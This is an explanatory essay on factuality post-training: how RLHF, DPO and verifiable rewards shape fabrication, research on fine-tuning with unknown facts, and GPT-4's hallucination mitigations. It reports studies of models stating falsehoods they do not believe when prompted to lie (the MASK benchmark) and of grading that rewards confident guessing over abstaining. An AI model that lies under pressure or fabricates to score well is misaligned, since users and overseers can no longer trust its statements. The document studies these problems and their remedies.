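# How AI developers say they train language models not to fabricate

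## What is factuality post-training, and what would a complete recipe contain?

Factuality post-training is the part of a language model's training meant to stop the model from inventing facts. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one fragment at a time, and they produce false sentences as fluently as true ones. In pre-training, developers fit a model to a very large body of text. In post-training, which covers everything afterwards, they teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and, with mixed success, keep to what is true. They publish part of how they do this, in several kinds of documents that vary widely in detail.

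In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, who works at OpenAI. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". A DeepSeek model gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and a Llama model gave a third title, from MIT in 2007. None had the title or the year right, and none had searched the web. Newer models may well do better on this question, partly because the paper is now on the web.

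### What each training stage does

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. This produces a base model, the starting point for post-training, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Given the dissertation question, it might do the same, or it might supply a title. Whether that title is right depends heavily on how often the fact appeared in the training text, because it can't be worked out from a general pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that, on arbitrary facts like this, a base model can be expected to hallucinate at least as often as the share of such facts that occur exactly once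 in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model can be expected to invent dates for at least a fifth of birthdays.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. People or a stronger model write example answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers usually calculate the loss only on the answer, so that the model learns to respond to prompts and not to write them. For the dissertation question, the example answer could be the true title or "I don't know". The model learns to imitate whichever answer is in the training data, and the basic procedure doesn't check whether it could have produced the title before fine-tuning.

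Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so developers also collect preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a mark on the better one. A pair might set GPT-4o's invented title against an admission that the model does not know. From many such pairs a reward model learns to give any answer a score r, such that the scores predict the labellers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

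The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the invented title scores 2 and the admission of ignorance scores 1, the model predicts that a labeller would pick the invented title about 73% of the time. This preference is plausible, because a labeller who does not look the title up sees that only one answer responds to the question.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises, averaged over prompts x and answers y, is

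r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that its starting version gave, and β sets how strongly training penalises drift from that version. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones it learned from, and it is imperfect even on those. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their own training group with 72.4% accuracy.

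Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can rewrite the RLHF objective so that the language model's own probabilities play the part of the score. The reward for an answer becomes β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training then minimises

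−log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the change is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. For the dissertation question, DPO makes abstention more likely if the developer has marked "I don't know" as the better answer, but makes invention more likely if the developer has marked the invented title as better.

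Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, and rewards the model only when the check confirms its answer. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The questions are usually mathematics problems, but a program could also check a dissertation title against a library catalogue. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong title. Kalai and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that are graded the same way. Because a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher average reward than abstaining, a developer who wants the model to abstain has to build a different reward.

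Many requests, such as one for a biography, have no single correct answer to check against. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) favors verifiable rewards where an objective check exists and falls back on a learned reward model where there is no clear correct answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, also reserves its learned reward model for open-ended quality. Many questions about the world fall between these two cases, because each claim in a long answer is true or false but no ready-made test covers the whole answer.

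The amounts of data have changed a lot. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Lambert puts Tülu 3 at roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models and then distilling them into one student model, which trains on its own outputs under the specialists' guidance. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

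### Kinds of error, and ways to avoid them

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a confident statement that is false or has no support in its source. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes these two kinds. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world made without reference to a supplied text, as in all three dissertation titles. A closed-domain hallucination is material that a model adds when told to use only a supplied text. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a short biography of Kalai that omits his dissertation, and the summary includes a dissertation title, that is a closed-domain hallucination even if the title is correct.

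*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead measures hallucination against what the model has had access to, either its training data or its input, and treats correctness about the world separately. By this definition, a model that faithfully repeats an error from its training data has not hallucinated. This is a reasonable way to locate the cause of a mistake, and different causes do call for different remedies. But the definition is hard for outsiders to apply, because they seldom know what the training data contained. *HalluLens* itself draws test questions from Wikipedia and assumes that most advanced models have trained on it.

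Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know. Several papers, including *HalluLens*, call this refusal, a word that elsewhere more often means declining on policy grounds, such as when a user asks for weapon instructions. Over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. A score that counts only correct answers does not distinguish abstention from fabrication, since neither is correct.

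Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. The confidence may be implicit, in the probability the model assigns to an answer, or explicit, in words such as "I think". Calibration differs from accuracy, so a model that usually gets dissertation titles wrong is still well calibrated if it gives each one suitably low confidence.

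### Factuality, faithfulness and honesty

People often use "factuality", "faithfulness" and "honesty" interchangeably for the property this training aims to produce. Factuality means that a model's claims match the world, faithfulness that they match a supplied text, and honesty, in its narrow sense, that they match what the model itself holds true. *Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes factuality from honesty by whether the output is compared with the facts or with the model's internal beliefs.

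A model can easily have one of these properties and lack another. If it summarizes a biography that wrongly dates the dissertation to 2005 and repeats the date, the summary is faithful but false. If it has no biography to work from but absorbed the same wrong date from its training data, and gives 2005 however it is asked, its answer is honest but false. If it gives the right year when asked plainly but writes 2005 in a press release because the user's instructions make the later date convenient, the statement is dishonest because the model has the right date.

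*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model states what it "holds true". It asks the model about a fact several times in neutral terms, treats a consistent answer as the model's belief, and then checks whether the model contradicts that answer when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This shows that a rise in factual accuracy is poor evidence of a rise in honesty. It does not give a rate of lying in ordinary use, because the prompts deliberately put pressure on the models, which date from early 2025 or before.

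Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates. By Ren and colleagues' test, a model that answers this inconsistently has no belief about the date, so it cannot be lying about it. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) rests on a related hypothesis, that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than repeating a falsehood it learned. If that is right, much of factuality training has more to do with getting a model to act on whether it has an answer than with supplying facts or preventing deceit.

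This is also why many authors use "honesty" broadly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions that include calibration and the ability to acknowledge limits, as well as not stating what one does not believe. Ouyang and colleagues wanted an honest model but saw no way to determine what it believed, so they measured truthfulness instead. A developer who announces "honesty training" may therefore mean any of several things, and only the details of the training show which.

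### Where developers publish the details

Developers publish those details, if at all, mostly in three kinds of document. A technical report, written mainly for other researchers, describes how a developer built a model and how well it performs. A system card describes a product's risks and what the developer did about them, including measures outside the model such as usage policies and monitoring for abuse. A model card is typically a shorter document that accompanies a released model and describes its intended uses, test results and known limits.

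None of these purposes requires a developer to explain its training. A system card can serve its purpose by reporting that fabrication fell, without identifying who labelled the training examples. Technical reports are more likely to describe training, but they don't always do so. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it would withhold its dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Lambert observes that the most complex models of recent years have been released without full details of their training.

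### A checklist for a complete recipe

A recipe here means everything another team would need to repeat the training step so that it can check a claim. A factuality recipe has six parts.

1. Target behaviour: what the model should do when it knows the answer, when it does not, and when it has a text to work from.
2. Source of prompts: where the training questions come from and how the developer selected them.
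3. Labelling: who or what decides that an answer is correct, fabricated or a proper abstention, and on what evidence.
4. Quantities and thresholds: how many examples the developer used, how many answers it sampled per question, and which cut-offs turned a measurement into a label.
5. Training stage and mixture: whether the data entered SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning, and in what proportion to everything else.
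6. Ablation or released data: a comparison of the same model with and without the ingredient, or the data themselves, so that others can check the effect.

A statement of target behaviour is the easiest of these to publish, but it constrains the model's actual behaviour the least. Two developers could both declare that their models should admit ignorance, run the same DPO algorithm on the same prompts, and end up with models that behave in opposite ways because one developer let hurried labellers mark confident titles as better. The threshold for deciding whether a model knows an answer has a similar effect and is less visible. If a developer samples ten answers to the dissertation question and two are right, the model should answer under a cut-off of one in ten but decline under a cut-off of five in ten.

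The mixture matters because factuality data are only one of many kinds of training data, and the others may make the model less factual. When a single release is built from ten specialist models, even describing where the factuality data were used may be complicated.

A before-and-after score cannot replace ablations, because it does not show which ingredient caused the change. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information on closed-domain tasks 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but this compares a model after all of its post-training with one that had none. Released data let outsiders run ablations themselves and find small errors in the written account that they could not find without the files. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that the paper on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, gives 939,104 prompts for its SFT mixture, whereas the dataset on the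 Hugging Face website contains 939,344, a trivial difference.

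## Why does fine-tuning make models fabricate?

Most published methods for training models to be factual build on an argument that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made in a 2023 talk. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate an answer whether or not it has the knowledge behind it. Suppose a labeller looks up Adam Kalai's dissertation and writes down the true title. If the model can't produce that title from what it learned in pre-training, the example mainly teaches it to answer questions about dissertations with something that looks like a title. Conversely, if the labeller writes "I don't know" when the model does know the answer, the model learns to withhold what it knows.

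If Schulman is right, checking that a training example is true isn't enough to tell whether it is good. A correct answer that is a good example for a large model could be a bad one for a small model that never learned the fact. Labellers can't tell which examples are good for a particular model, and copying answers from a stronger model doesn't help, because that model often knows more. The obvious remedy is to find out what the model being trained knows before writing the labels, a principle Meta adopted for Llama 3.

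### Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the conjecture. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question under ten different prompts, each with four solved examples. For each prompt, they collected 16 random samples and one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

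They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each category alone. The last two columns show each copy's accuracy on the full test set at its best point in training and after 50 epochs (passes through the data).

| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Accuracy, best point | Accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
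| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, samples sometimes right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

In the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues fixed the size of the training set and varied the share of Unknown questions from none to all. The training and test sets had no subjects or answers in common, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pre-training. It would fail on facts it had never known in any case, so a fall in the test score meant it was now failing on facts it used to know.

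The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones, and at that point removing the Unknown examples from the data made almost no difference. The damage came later, as the model went on to memorise them. A linear regression across all the runs gave

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned)

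where both quantities are shares of the training set. Learning an Unknown example cost about as much accuracy as learning a known one gained. The copy that trained only on Unknown facts shows the effect at its starkest: on test questions in the HighlyKnown category, its accuracy went from 95.6% at its best point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

The best training examples were facts the model sometimes got right (MaybeKnown), rather than facts it always got right (HighlyKnown). Training on MaybeKnown instead of HighlyKnown examples raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. A developer who keeps only the facts a model always gets right would lose this benefit, so the exact cut-off for "known" matters a good deal.

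Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know" in a training set that was half Unknown. At its best point, the resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the original answers. Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about seven right answers per hundred questions. When training continued to 50 epochs, the relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered held steady, while the other model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

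These experiments cover one model and one-line answers. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) extended them to long answers with three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text that mixed known and unknown facts reduced the share of claims in its biographies that Wikipedia supported from 33% to 25%. Restricting the training data to popular subjects, a rough stand-in for what the model knows, raised that share only to 28% and barely helped the two Mistral models. Either popularity is a poor measure of what a model knows, or unknown facts account for only part of the drop in long answers.

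### What a model does when it has no answer

Schulman's argument is about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, rather than whether it forgets facts it already knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model struggles to learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions but can still reduce its training loss by learning what such answers look like on average. It would then give this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

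To test whether unfamiliar training examples shape how a model guesses, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They arranged the data so that the right answer was equally often A, B, C or D for familiar questions, but always B or C for unfamiliar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions drifted towards half B and half C. A model trained on data without this skew drifted towards an even spread over all four letters. Knowledge of the subjects can't explain a preference for B and C, so it must have come from the unfamiliar training examples.

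Kang and colleagues also trained models on trivia questions. When they labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", the model abstained more as test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, its answers no longer varied with familiarity. Abstention labels assigned without regard to what the model knows therefore teach it to abstain on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. This experiment is the closest thing to a test of the part of Schulman's argument about withholding.

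There is good evidence, at least in a small model, that fine-tuning data shape what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. It is less clear whether the same mechanism explains the forgetting that Gekhman and colleagues found. They thought it did, because accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion. The team first reproduced the forgetting on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Then they invented places and taught a model which country each one was in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

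The model learned the invented facts perfectly, whether their names resembled real ones or were random identifiers. After it had learned a million of them, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points with the realistic names, but by at most 4 points with the random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar way. If the harm came instead from practising answers without knowledge, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. In a further test with 10,000 facts, forgetting rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names came closer to real cities in the model's internal representations.

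I find this persuasive as an account of forgetting, but someone who favours Schulman's explanation could reply that the model learned to fabricate answers only about things with strange identifiers.

It also doesn't refute the findings of Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues measured only facts the model had known well, not how it responds to questions it can't answer.

### Why grading rewards a guess

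Even with careful labels, models would still have some incentive to fabricate. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication begins in pre-training and persists through post-training because of how developers grade their models.

The pre-training half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Anyone can turn a language model into a true-or-false classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If no classifier could separate true statements from false ones, as with the birthdays of people who never appear in the data, then the model must also produce false ones. In symbols,

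error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − (valid statements / erroneous statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is measured on a test made up of half valid statements and half errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The middle term is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

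Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain in these cases. But most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

while abstaining scores 0. As with the dissertation title, a guess never costs anything. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that know the same things, one of which admits uncertainty while the other always guesses. The guesser ranks higher on every benchmark of this kind, so a developer who selects models by their benchmark scores will tend to select guessers.

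The fix that they propose is to charge for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 · 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. Kalai and colleagues want scoring of this sort in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

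Kang and colleagues had already run what amounts to a test of this, using reinforcement learning. They gave one model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, which is right-or-wrong grading on a different scale. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. Another model received 0 for abstaining, with the other rewards unchanged, and it increasingly abstained. By the same algebra as above, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 60% sure. Later rewards for factual accuracy that score abstentions separately from wrong answers use the same principle.

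How well the threshold works depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. If a model is right 60% of the time when it is "80% sure", then with t = 0.75 each such answer loses 0.6 points on average, so abstaining would score higher. The argument about benchmarks shows what the incentives are, but not how strongly they affect any particular model. A developer can publish right-or-wrong scores and train on a different reward.

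### The cost in calibration

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers suggests that there is a trade-off between fabricating less and staying calibrated. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first derived the result about facts that occur once in the training data. Their version has the form

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − (small corrections)

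Under the bound, a model can fabricate less only if more of the facts appear repeatedly in its training data or if it becomes miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala think this fits developers' existing use of post-training, which reduces hallucination with some loss of calibration. They also stress that the bound doesn't make every fabrication inevitable. For example, article titles usually appear many times on the web, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references.

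Their evidence for the trade-off in practice is a pair of charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which show that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. The charts cover the combined effect of all post-training, so they can't show that the work on hallucination caused the change. They also measure a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem, where a model is calibrated if it produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text. A model that answers "I don't know" where the web would have supplied a date could fail that test even if it reports its confidence honestly.

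The theorem's notion of a fact is also unusual. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in this framework is a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The theorem explains well why a good predictor of text will make things up, but it doesn't establish how much calibration, in the everyday sense, a model must lose for a given reduction in false answers.

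### When a model learns from its own mistakes

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning can also train false claims into a model, even though the model practises on its own answers and no labeller supplies outside facts, as in Schulman's problem. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the usual reward depends only on the final answer. If that answer is right, training makes the whole chain more likely, including any false statements in it. In their example, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then gives the correct answer, Mount Everest.

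The researchers trained six open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and QuALITY covers articles and short books, whose contents the models first learned in additional pre-training. The researchers extracted false claims from chains that ended in a right answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question whose options were the false claim and three plausible distractors. They then compared how often the model picked its own false claim just before training on it and at later checkpoints.

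The rate rose by 4.83 points on average. For false claims that the models made about questions outside the training set, it rose by 0.17 points, so a general sharpening of the model's preferences can't explain the difference. Models memorised claims they had retracted almost exactly as strongly as the rest. When the researchers replaced one distractor with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice, models chose it 7.23 points less often after training on the false claim than before. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in RLHF, reduced the memorisation on QuALITY by only about half a point.

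The effect was strongest on the hardest questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this comes from GRPO, the training algorithm, which scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. A single right answer among many wrong ones gets an especially large boost, and so do the false claims in its reasoning chain. This is awkward for developers because, in mathematics, reinforcement learning helps most on hard questions.

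Picking a false statement from a list is easier than volunteering it, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't claim to have measured how often models repeat these claims in ordinary answers. They did find that the probability of writing the false claims also rose, by a modest 5 points or so, and accuracy on test questions improved under the same kind of training. But between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim, depending on the model and dataset, so the models have many false claims to memorise.

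### Large models and new facts

All of these experiments use models far smaller than those leading developers sell. Larger models might forget less because they already know more, so fewer of the facts in a given dataset are new to them. Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account of their results also predicts less interference as a model's internal representations gain dimensions. But Atmakuru and Goyal saw no clear decline in forgetting as models grew. On TriviaQA, the effect was slightly larger in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 4-billion one. Nobody outside the large developers can easily run the test at full scale. For PaLM 2-S alone, Gekhman and colleagues had to generate more than 15 million answers just to sort the questions.

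Developers sometimes want fine-tuning to add knowledge, such as facts about a company's products. Stopping training early, as Gekhman and colleagues recommend, prevents most of the increase in fabrication, but largely because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues got a similar result by updating only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format and kept its old knowledge but learned just 1% of the new facts.

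Their more useful method is self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on questions it can already answer, freeze a copy, and then continue training on known and unknown facts together, penalizing the model when its output probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell about 15 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning but about 2 points with self-distillation, and the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts. Self-distillation also helped with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, where the fall was 1.7 points instead of 7.4.

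This is a strong reply to the view that fine-tuning can't add knowledge safely, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it addresses only half of the problem. Every training question in the controlled experiments still came with an answer, so a model could keep all its old facts and learn the new ones without learning to say "I don't know" about the rest.

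## How was GPT-4 trained to hallucinate less?

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI trained it to reduce open-domain and closed-domain hallucination, using a separate method for each. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes both methods under the heading "Model Mitigations", in a passage otherwise mostly about harmful requests. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, but the account is still worth reading closely because it explains one of the methods step by step.

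Both methods add data to the ordinary RLHF that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. According to OpenAI, the work on hallucination changed only the comparisons used to train the reward model. Neither method gave GPT-4 the ability to look things up, which OpenAI's 2021 web-browsing model, WebGPT, had.

### Flagged answers from ChatGPT

To reduce open-domain hallucination, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual and gathered further labelled comparisons to train its reward models, according to a single sentence in the system card. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), posted about three weeks after the launch, adds that the flagged answers were a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy.

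A user's flag identifies a bad answer, but a preference pair also needs a better one, and OpenAI doesn't say where the better answers came from. If a user who knew Adam Kalai's work flagged an invented title for his dissertation, for example, a labeller might have looked up the true title or ranked several new attempts by the model. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "I don't know" counted as better than an invented title, so it's unclear whether this data trained GPT-4 to abstain.

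Users are a sensible source of error reports because they ask the questions the model will actually face, and some of them know the subject better than any hired labeller. But they can only flag the errors they notice, so an invented title that looks right to every reader never enters the data. In the system card, OpenAI warns that people challenge a model less as they come to trust it and as its mistakes get harder to spot. If so, user reports should become less useful as models improve.

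During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score new answers on subjects that no labeller has checked. If it hasn't learned the title of a dissertation, it can't penalize a false title for being false and can only score the answer on how it sounds. Training on flagged errors might therefore make GPT-4 more cautious about the kinds of question that ChatGPT often got wrong, without making the reward model much better at distinguishing true titles from false ones.

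### Why a supplied text is easier to check

Using GPT-4 to check answers would have been cheaper than relying on ChatGPT's users. On the model's launch page, OpenAI called it "surprisingly capable of checking its own work", though in the context of grading tests. But a model without a search tool can check claims about the world only against its own memory. If GPT-4 has learned the wrong year for a dissertation, it will probably approve that year when asked to look for mistakes.

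When GPT-4 works from a supplied text, the prompt contains everything needed to check its answer. For example, if it has summarised a notice about a library's roof repairs, it can check whether the notice mentions a cost without knowing what the repairs actually cost. This probably explains why OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate the closed-domain data and people to find open-domain errors, though OpenAI doesn't state this reasoning.

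The contrast isn't absolute, because asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal a gap in its knowledge if its answers are inconsistent, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates for Kalai's birthday. OpenAI doesn't mention using repeated questions this way for GPT-4.

### The self-checking loop

An invented example illustrates how OpenAI's process would work. A user asks for a summary that uses only the text of this notice: "Northgate Library will close on 3 June for roof repairs and reopen in September. Borrowers can return books to the Mill Street branch. Loans will not renew automatically during the closure."

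1. GPT-4 answers the prompt. Its summary is accurate except that it puts the cost of the repairs at £40,000.
2. GPT-4 gets the prompt and the summary, with an instruction to list all hallucinations. It lists the cost. If it had found nothing, there would have been nothing to correct and so no pair.
3. GPT-4 gets the prompt, the summary and the list, with an instruction to rewrite the summary without the hallucinations. The new version drops the cost but adds that a storm damaged the roof.
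4. GPT-4 checks the new version in the same way. It lists the storm, so the process repeats. The next rewrite drops the storm, the check finds nothing, and OpenAI keeps the pair.

The pair consists of the first summary, with its invented cost, and the final one, which counts as better. The version with the storm isn't used. OpenAI allowed up to five repeats and mixed the resulting pairs into the reward model's training data. It doesn't say whether each repeat starts from the latest rewrite, as in this example, or from the first summary. It also doesn't say what it did with answers that failed every time, though presumably it discarded them.

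This design needs no human labour, and it has the further advantage that the two answers in a pair can be almost identical. Here the main difference is that one includes a hallucinated figure of £40,000. Two independently written summaries would also differ in length, tone and order, and the reward model could learn to reward any of those differences instead.

However, the easiest way to pass the check is to write less. "The library is closing" contains no hallucination, but it leaves out most of what a borrower needs. If the rewrites tend to be shorter than the originals, the reward model may partly learn to prefer short answers. OpenAI doesn't report whether it controlled for length or checked the rewrites for missing facts.

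### What five tries do to the labels

OpenAI gives no success rates for the loop, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the first check finds hallucinations in 1,000 answers, and each rewrite has a 60% chance of being free of hallucinations. The check catches 80% of faulty rewrites and never flags a clean one.

In each round, 60% of the rewrites are clean and pass. Another 8% (0.4 × 0.2) contain hallucinations but pass because the check misses them, and the remaining 32% are rewritten again. Of every 1,000 answers, about 3 (0.32⁵) still have no acceptable rewrite after five rounds. The other 997 become pairs, and in about 117 of those (12%), the supposedly clean answer contains a hallucination.

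A single try would have produced 680 pairs, of which 80, also 12%, had a faulty rewrite. The extra tries produce more data but don't lower the share of faulty rewrites. They can even raise it, because some texts are harder to summarise than others. Suppose rewrites come out clean 70% of the time for 800 easy texts but only 20% of the time for 200 hard ones. The average is still 60%, and the check is as good as before.

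| | Pairs after one try | With a faulty rewrite | Pairs after five tries | With a faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy texts | 608 | 48 | 799 | 63 |
| 200 hard texts | 72 | 32 | 179 | 79 |
| All | 680 | 80 (12%) | 978 | 142 (15%) |

Most of the hard texts fail and drop out with one try, but most eventually pass with five, often because the check missed something. A developer might still prefer the larger dataset, since a model most needs practice on hard texts, but the decision depends on how accurate the checker is.

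The label can be right even when the rewrite contains a mistake. If both summaries wrongly say that loans renew automatically, and only the first invents a cost, then the final summary is better. The reward model learns from the pair to prefer the summary without the invented cost, but learns nothing about the loans. The label is wrong when the rewrite introduces the mistake. Suppose the first summary had the loans right, and GPT-4 dropped the word "not" while removing the £40,000. The first summary would be better for a borrower, because a false figure for the cost does no harm and an overdue book might, but the reward model would learn to prefer the final one.

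GPT-4 did make mistakes like this as a checker. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024), a study of how well models grade summaries, describes a case in which the researchers took a sentence copied word for word from a conversation about a card charge and inserted "not" to reverse its meaning. GPT-4 missed the "not" every time it scored the sentence, although it handled many other negations correctly. The calculation above treats each check in the loop as an independent chance to catch an error. If GPT-4 misses a particular kind of error every time, every rewrite with only that error passes at the first attempt. First answers with only that error never produce a pair, so the training data contain no examples that discourage it.

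### The reported gains

On internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. OpenAI also published a chart of the open-domain results in nine categories, including history, science, code and business, and GPT-4 scored higher in all of them. A score of 100% would mean the model's answers agreed with ideal human responses on every question.

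The launch page puts the factuality gain at 40%. If this is the 19-point gain expressed in relative terms, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so GPT-4 still failed about a third of the questions. The launch page makes clear that OpenAI chose these questions to be difficult. OpenAI's safety post three weeks later says only that GPT-4 is 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, which readers could easily take as a claim about everyday use.

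The way OpenAI built the open-domain test probably favors the newer model. It took real-world data that someone had flagged as not factual, reviewed it, and wrote a factual version where it could. If the flags came from ChatGPT users, as the training flags did, the questions were ones that an earlier OpenAI model had got wrong. A test made from one model's mistakes would give that model a much lower score than another model that makes equally many mistakes on different questions. The training data also came from flagged answers, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it kept the two sets separate.

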